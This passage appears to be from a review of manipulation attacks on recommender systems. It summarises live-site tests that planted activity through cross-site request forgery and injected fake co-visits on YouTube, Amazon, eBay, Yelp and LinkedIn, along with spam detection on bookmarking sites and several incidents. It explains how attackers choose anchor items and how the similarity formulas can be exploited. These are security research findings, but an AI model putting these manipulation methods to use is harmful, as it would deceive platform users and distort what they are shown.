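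The gains for the average attack were mixed. Anelli and colleagues highlight a 10.2% improvement against item-based filtering, but in their results that figure is for matrix factorisation on the film ratings, where the hit ratio rose from 48.9% to 53.9%. The gain against item-based filtering was about 7%.

An attacker could probably use a site's public tags instead of DBpedia to pick filler items whose tags resemble the target's, without adding any tags. Anelli and colleagues didn't try this.

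The love/hate attack beat every other attack in the table by a wide margin, and similarity did not improve it. In this promoting version, the fake accounts give random items the lowest possible rating and don't rate the target, so the target rises as those items fall. Clicks can't reproduce this attack because they can't express a low rating.

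## Tests and incidents on live platforms

The attacks described so far ran on researchers' own copies of the data. Two groups of researchers have also tried their attacks on live sites and measured what users were shown afterwards. Several sites have found fake activity by other people, but these incidents are mostly evidence of an attempt and seldom show how much the recommendations changed.

The two tests date from 2013 and 2017, and the sites have changed their systems since, so the success rates below apply to the services as they were then.

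### Changing one person's history

In *Take This Personally*, Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013) added false activity to genuine users' records without using fake accounts. When a person visited a web page that the researchers controlled, the page made her browser contact YouTube, Google or Amazon in the background, and the service recorded the activity as hers. Security researchers call this cross-site request forgery.

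The attack affected only the person who visited the page. It changed which relations between items the service applied to her, but not the relations themselves, which the service still learned from everyone else's behaviour. Poisoning with fake profiles, by contrast, can affect people who never encounter the attacker.

| Service | What the researchers promoted | Accounts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
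| YouTube | 25 videos from each of 100 popular channels | New | At least one of them appeared beside every one of 114 test videos |
| YouTube | 15 videos from one modest channel | 22 volunteers | For 14 volunteers, at least one appeared beside all three videos they watched |
| Google, using recent searches | 2,136 web pages | New | 371 of 846 first-page results moved up, and 358 of 1,290 lower results reached the first page |
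| Google, using the whole search history | 15,979 web pages | New | 851 of 4,959 first-page results moved up, and 80 of 11,020 lower results reached the first page |
| Amazon | 3,200 best-sellers | New | About 78% appeared on the user's home page |

The perfect score on YouTube came from new accounts, which had no other history, so the planted videos had no competition for the two suggestions that YouTube based on a viewer's past. On the volunteers' accounts, which had long histories, the success rate was 64%. With only 22 volunteers, the true rate could plausibly be between about 40% and 80%. Xing and colleagues also tried only one channel on these accounts, to limit the inconvenience to the volunteers.

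Ten volunteers let Xing and colleagues examine their accounts. Longer viewing histories seemed to give some protection, but one account with almost 3,500 viewings showed the planted videos nearly 80% of the time. The researchers noticed that YouTube favoured longer videos, and that this person's other recommendations were short.

On Google, planting a few recent searches worked fairly often, but the effect lasted for at most four further searches or ten minutes. Planting searches that influenced the longer-term profile worked less often, but its effect lasted longer. In a check of 100 successful cases, 72% of the pages kept their better position after 60 unrelated searches.

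The longer-term figure also reflects some selection, because the researchers tried 25 random sets of search words for each web page and counted a success if any set worked. This is realistic, since an attacker could do the same on his own account before approaching anyone, but a single guess would succeed less often than the rate in the table. On ten volunteers' accounts, 97% of the short-term attacks that had worked on new accounts still worked, compared with 78% of the longer-term ones.

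Amazon is the most interesting case for the question of transfer. Four of the five lists on its home page started from products the customer had recently viewed and showed products that people bought together with them. A free fake view could therefore bring up recommendations calculated from purchases. The shop model in the previous section had a similar weakness, but it also learned from the fake views, while Amazon only used them to choose which purchase relations to look up.

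Unpopular products were harder to promote because few purchases linked them to other products. Among 3,000 randomly chosen products, fake views succeeded at least half the time for those ranked in the top 2,000 of their category, and the success rate fell as less popular products were included. Attempts to promote gift cards failed 95% of the time, partly because Amazon kept recommending its own gift cards.

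For any of this, an attacker needed to know roughly how a user's history affected their recommendations, which he could learn from published descriptions or by experimenting with a new account. He also had to find items that the site already treated as related to his target. He didn't need the site's data or its exact algorithm.

The researchers limited the harm by using new accounts and volunteers, so no unsuspecting user received a false history. Their paper describes no ethics review and no report to the three companies. They say each service could stop these attacks with fairly simple measures, such as accepting only requests that carry a token issued by its own site. But that would also keep the service from recording what people do on other sites, data the company wants.

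One part of the study did change shared data. Xing and colleagues uploaded two short videos to a new YouTube channel and asked volunteers to watch them one after the other. The volunteers were the only viewers, and the videos received 65 and 68 views. That was enough for YouTube to recommend one video to new accounts that had the other in their history. New accounts without it in their history didn't get the recommendation.

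The same group later studied advertising. *Your online interests-Pwned!* (Meng, Xing and colleagues, 2014) describes how a website owner could plant false interests in visitors' profiles so that higher-paying advertisers would target them on that site. The owner could profit this way without having a product to promote.

### Fake visits that change the list for everyone

Many sites build lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed" from co-visitation data, which records which items are visited by the same people. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, attacked these lists by adding fake co-visitations to the data. The attack resembles a piggyback attack on a tagging site, except that the two items acquire the same visitors instead of the same tags.

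Yang and colleagues modelled the similarity between items $i$ and $j$ as

$$s_{ij}=\frac{w_{ij}}{f(w_i,w_j)}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of times that people visited both items and $w_i$ and $w_j$ are each item's total visits. According to published descriptions, YouTube's $f$ was the product $w_i w_j$ and Amazon's was its square root, which gives the cosine. A script that visits a target item together with a well-chosen "anchor" item raises $w_{ij}$ and may put the target on the anchor's list.

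In the product version, if every visit to the target $t$ is fake and paired with the same anchor $j$, then $w_{jt}=w_t$, the two cancel, and the similarity is $1/w_j$. This is the maximum, because no item can share more visits with the anchor than it has in total. A single fake visit would therefore give an unknown video the maximum score, which explains why YouTube left out videos with fewer views than some threshold. That threshold was the main obstacle for a new target.

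The same formula also limits an attacker who wants the target to appear on many lists. If he divides his fake visits equally among $n$ anchors, the target's similarity to each is $1/(n\,w_j)$, however many visits he makes. With a hundred anchors, the target would outrank only those videos on a given anchor's list that share less than 1% of their views with that anchor. Yang and colleagues' calculated plan treats each anchor separately, so it omits this dilution. Under Amazon's cosine formula, extra visits would help, because the similarity grows with the square root of their number.

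#### What the attacker knew

Yang and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. At the highest, the attacker has the site's whole record of visits. At the middle level, the attacker can see the recommendation lists and each item's popularity, as on YouTube, which displays view counts. At the lowest, the attacker sees only the lists and has to estimate popularity from clues such as the number of reviews. Yang and colleagues put eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn in this group.

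In a simulation with 100,000 items, the least informed attacker gained almost a third as much exposure for the target as the best informed, so hiding information reduces an attack's effect but doesn't prevent it. In a catalogue where items had between 100 and 20,000 views, showing view counts only as ranges 2,000 views wide reduced the effect of a moderately informed attacker by about 40%.

#### What happened on five sites

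Yang and colleagues chose 20 items to promote and 20 to demote on each live site. They spent about a week estimating what they didn't know, then three weeks attacking. They used one computer and a service costing about $10 a month that made the computer's visits appear to come from different places.

YouTube gave the strongest results. A promoted video appeared beside more than 200 other videos on average, and more than half of the attempts on individual anchors worked. The anchors' view counts totaled more than 600,000 for each promoted video, but that total counts views the anchors had collected before the promoted video appeared beside them. If the anchors had taken two years to collect those views and continued at the same rate, the promoted video would appear in suggestion lists about 800 times a day, and only some viewers would click on it.

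The number of fake co-visits per video is unclear. The researchers made about 2,400 in each twelve-hour period, or 100,000 over three weeks, but they don't state whether this was for all 40 videos or for each one. If it was for all 40, each video received about 2,500. If it was for each one, the computer would have had to play hundreds of videos at once, since it kept each one open for about three minutes.

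The other sites were harder to move, partly because of how they handled visits.

- **eBay** gave much more weight to visits from registered users, so the researchers had to open ten accounts. They succeeded on a smaller share of anchors than on YouTube.
- **Amazon** based these lists on views only for products with fewer than about five purchases in some recent period, and used purchases for the rest. Yang and colleagues didn't try to fake purchases, because they would have had to pay for the products. They also dropped anchors from their results when Amazon replaced the view-based list during the test, so the reported figures cover only slow-selling products.
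- **Yelp** recommends restaurants in the same city, which leaves fewer anchors to choose from. A promoted restaurant still reached the lists of more than 20 others on average. Some restaurants kept their places whatever the researchers did, possibly because they had paid for them or because Yelp also took reviews into account.
- **LinkedIn** asked for so much personal information that the researchers used five real people's accounts. A promoted profile gained about 15 appearances on other people's pages.

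The rules that helped on eBay and Amazon make each record that counts harder to fake, because they require an account or a payment.

If a shop bases its recommendations on purchases wherever it has enough of them, fake views can affect only its least popular products. The sellers of those products have the most to gain from a place on the recommendation list.

Demoting an item took more effort than promoting one, because Yang and colleagues couldn't remove genuine visits. To push an item off a list, they had to promote the items ranked below it until those items overtook it.

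They also tested the attack on YouTube's personal recommendations, using 25 of their own accounts as victims. Each account watched up to 100 videos, but the attack used only its lists of liked and subscribed videos, which were public at the time. The share of accounts with the target in their top ten recommendations rose with the number of fake co-visits. Unlike the attack by Xing and colleagues, this one required no contact with the victim's browser.

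The weakest point of the live tests is the lack of a comparison group. Recommendation lists change on their own over three weeks, and the researchers don't report how often videos join or leave a list without an attack. This matters most for demotion, where a target that disappeared for ordinary reasons would have counted as a success. It is less of a problem for promotion, because an arbitrary video is unlikely to appear beside 200 others by chance.

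#### Safeguards

Yang and colleagues kept the attacks small, reported them to the companies and confirmed that the study was exempt from review by their university's ethics board. They accepted some risk to outsiders because they couldn't test a live system without affecting it, and real users will have seen recommendations caused by the attacks. On LinkedIn, the "items" were about 1,200 people connected to the five account holders. These people hadn't agreed to the test, and pushing some of their profiles off other people's pages may have reduced visits to those profiles.

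By the time the study appeared, Google researchers had described a new deep-learning recommender for YouTube. Yang and colleagues write that they don't know whether their attack would work on it. They took their description of Amazon's method from a 2003 article, so it may have been out of date when they ran the test.

### Spam accounts on bookmarking sites

Spammers targeted tagging sites early. *The Anti-social Tagger* (Krause, Schmitz and colleagues, 2008) reports that spammers could easily manipulate a bookmarking site's pages of recent posts, popular posts and posts with a particular tag, so that people who searched these pages got unsolicited, often commercial websites.

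The best-documented site is BibSonomy, which also supplied data for the simulated tag attacks. Its operators, Hotho, Krause and colleagues (2008), labelled the site's users by hand and then released a copy of its data for a spam-detection competition (*ECML PKDD Discovery Challenge 2008*). Two competitors, Bogers and van den Bosch, published the following counts.

| | Spammers | Other users |
|---|---|---|
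| Accounts | 29,248 | 2,467 |
| Average posts per account | 55.6 | 108.9 |
| Average tags per post | 8.2 | 3.0 |
| Tag assignments | 13.3 million | 0.8 million |

The last row is labeled "resources", but its figures match accounts times posts times tags almost exactly, so they must be tag assignments. Spammers made up 92% of the accounts and produced 86% of the posts and 94% of the tag assignments. They attached nearly three times as many tags to each post as other users did, as one would expect if they wanted a link to appear under as many tags as possible.

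In most of the simulated attacks, the fake accounts numbered at most a few percent of the genuine users. BibSonomy had about twelve spammers for each genuine user, and they had registered despite captchas (puzzles meant to keep out automated sign-ups). This difference in numbers overstates the difference in threat, because the spammers advertised many different websites while the simulated accounts all worked for one target.

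Spammers on BibSonomy may not have cared about its recommendations. According to Hotho and colleagues, they wanted to attract people to advertising sites and to get links from popular sites to raise their pages' rank in Google. The second aim requires only that the link exists on BibSonomy, even if no user ever sees it.

Delicious also had a spam problem. Wetzker, Zimmermann and Bauckhage (2008), in *Analyzing Social Bookmarking Systems*, examined almost 150 million of its bookmarks and concluded that researchers need to limit the influence of spam before they can learn much from such data. Simulations that add fake users to a downloaded folksonomy, and treat the existing users as genuine, may therefore start from data that already contains fake ones.

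#### Catching the spammers

The spam on BibSonomy was easy to recognise in bulk. The best of the competition's 13 entries scored an AUC of 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing. Bogers and van den Bosch compared the words in a new user's posts with those of known spammers and known genuine users. Their method scored 0.98 on data they had set aside and 0.94 on the official test data, so it was less accurate on new users.

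From 2008, BibSonomy ran its own classifier, which hid the posts of users it labelled as spammers and restricted their access. *You Shall Not Pass* (Kater and Jäschke, 2016) describes the study by Krause and colleagues that led to this classifier. The study used 25 features, such as digits in the username, the number of spammers who had registered from the same internet address, the number of tags per post, and how often the user shared tags with known spammers. The study's best result was an AUC of 0.936.

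By November 2015 the administrators had marked 180,376 accounts as spammers and 3,614 as normal, a ratio of about 50 to 1. Kater and Jäschke put the ratio for all registrations at more than 150 to 1. The lower ratio excludes accounts that only the software had classified. Since the site hid much of this spam soon after it appeared, the totals measure how often people tried to abuse the tags but are a poor measure of what visitors saw.

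Kater and Jäschke wanted to stop spammers before they posted anything, using only the details that people give when they register. Their best combination of features had an AUC of 0.912, but a high AUC can be misleading when spammers far outnumber normal users. A version with all the features missed only 5,551 of the 180,376 spammers (3%) but wrongly flagged 2,478 of the 3,614 normal users (69%). They say that a working system would need a stricter threshold. Any site with so few genuine users has this problem, because even a detector that looks accurate overall can drive most of them away.

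### A joke, a shop, a blocking campaign and fake plays

In 2008 Paul Lamere described how users of the music site Last.fm had tagged Paris Hilton "brutal death metal". This was presumably a joke, but it has the form of an overload attack, since anyone who looked for that kind of music by its tag might be offered a pop singer's songs. A system that ignored the words but treated tagging as a sign of interest could still have been affected, because it would have counted those users as her fans.

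In 2021, Li and colleagues reported on fake clicks on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, that tie a target product to a popular one, and on a way to detect them. Yang and colleagues had tested the same strategy, but on Taobao it was used by people who expected to profit from it. This is the clearest case here of an attack aimed at the recommendations themselves. However, a study of detected clicks covers only the attacks that the detector can recognise, and it can't show how well the target product would have sold without the fake clicks.

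CVE-2023-29218, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, concerns the recommendation algorithm that Twitter published in 2023. According to the entry, a group of accounts could harm another user's standing by unfollowing, muting and blocking them together. Unlike clicks, these actions express dislike, so an attacker can use them to demote somebody directly. The entry is only a report of a weakness, and nobody can tell from the published code alone how much a given number of blocks would have affected a user's standing on the running service.

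Fake plays on music services such as Deezer are the hardest to interpret, because they look the same whatever their purpose. Streaming services pay royalties according to how often people play a track, so a person who has a program play his own songs all day can earn money even if no recommender ever suggests them. Some fake plays may also be meant to push a song up the charts or into recommendations. A count of fraudulent streams is therefore poor evidence of attacks on recommenders, though it is good evidence that fake behaviour is common.

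### Fake visits on a site that also has ratings

An attack with fake rating profiles could also affect the "also viewed" lists on a shop that records both ratings and page visits. A person who rates a product will usually open its page first, so a fake account that rates the target and thirty fillers in one session may also leave thirty false co-visits with the target, although the attack's designer chose the fillers for another purpose. Yang and colleagues state that such attacks don't apply to a system that uses co-visitation, because it has no table of ratings, but that reason applies only to the scores and not to the page visits.

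Transfer in the opposite direction, from visits to ratings, is less likely to happen by accident, because a script that only visits pages leaves no ratings. The visits could change a predicted rating only if the site's model also used them, as the extended SVD++ model would. Neither group of researchers measured predicted ratings. The Yelp test comes closest, since Yelp collects star ratings and may have used reviews in its lists, but the researchers recorded only which restaurants appeared in them.

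Prices are another reason not to assume that these results apply to rating-based systems. Xing and colleagues found sellers on freelance websites offering 40,000 YouTube views for $15, or about 0.04 cents per view. At that price, an attacker can afford to waste most of his clicks. A method that needs thousands of fake visits may therefore be practical on a video site but not in a shop that accepts reviews only from buyers, even if both recommenders use the same formula.

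An outsider who attacks a live recommender can't tell whether the attack failed because the algorithm resisted it, because the site deleted the fake records, or because genuine users changed their habits that week, but the operator can. BibSonomy's operators had the full data and a hand-made list of the spammers, so they could have calculated every user's recommendations with and without the 29,248 accounts and compared the lists. On a site with ratings, the operator could remove only the fake visits or only the fake ratings, which would show how much each kind of record contributed to the damage.
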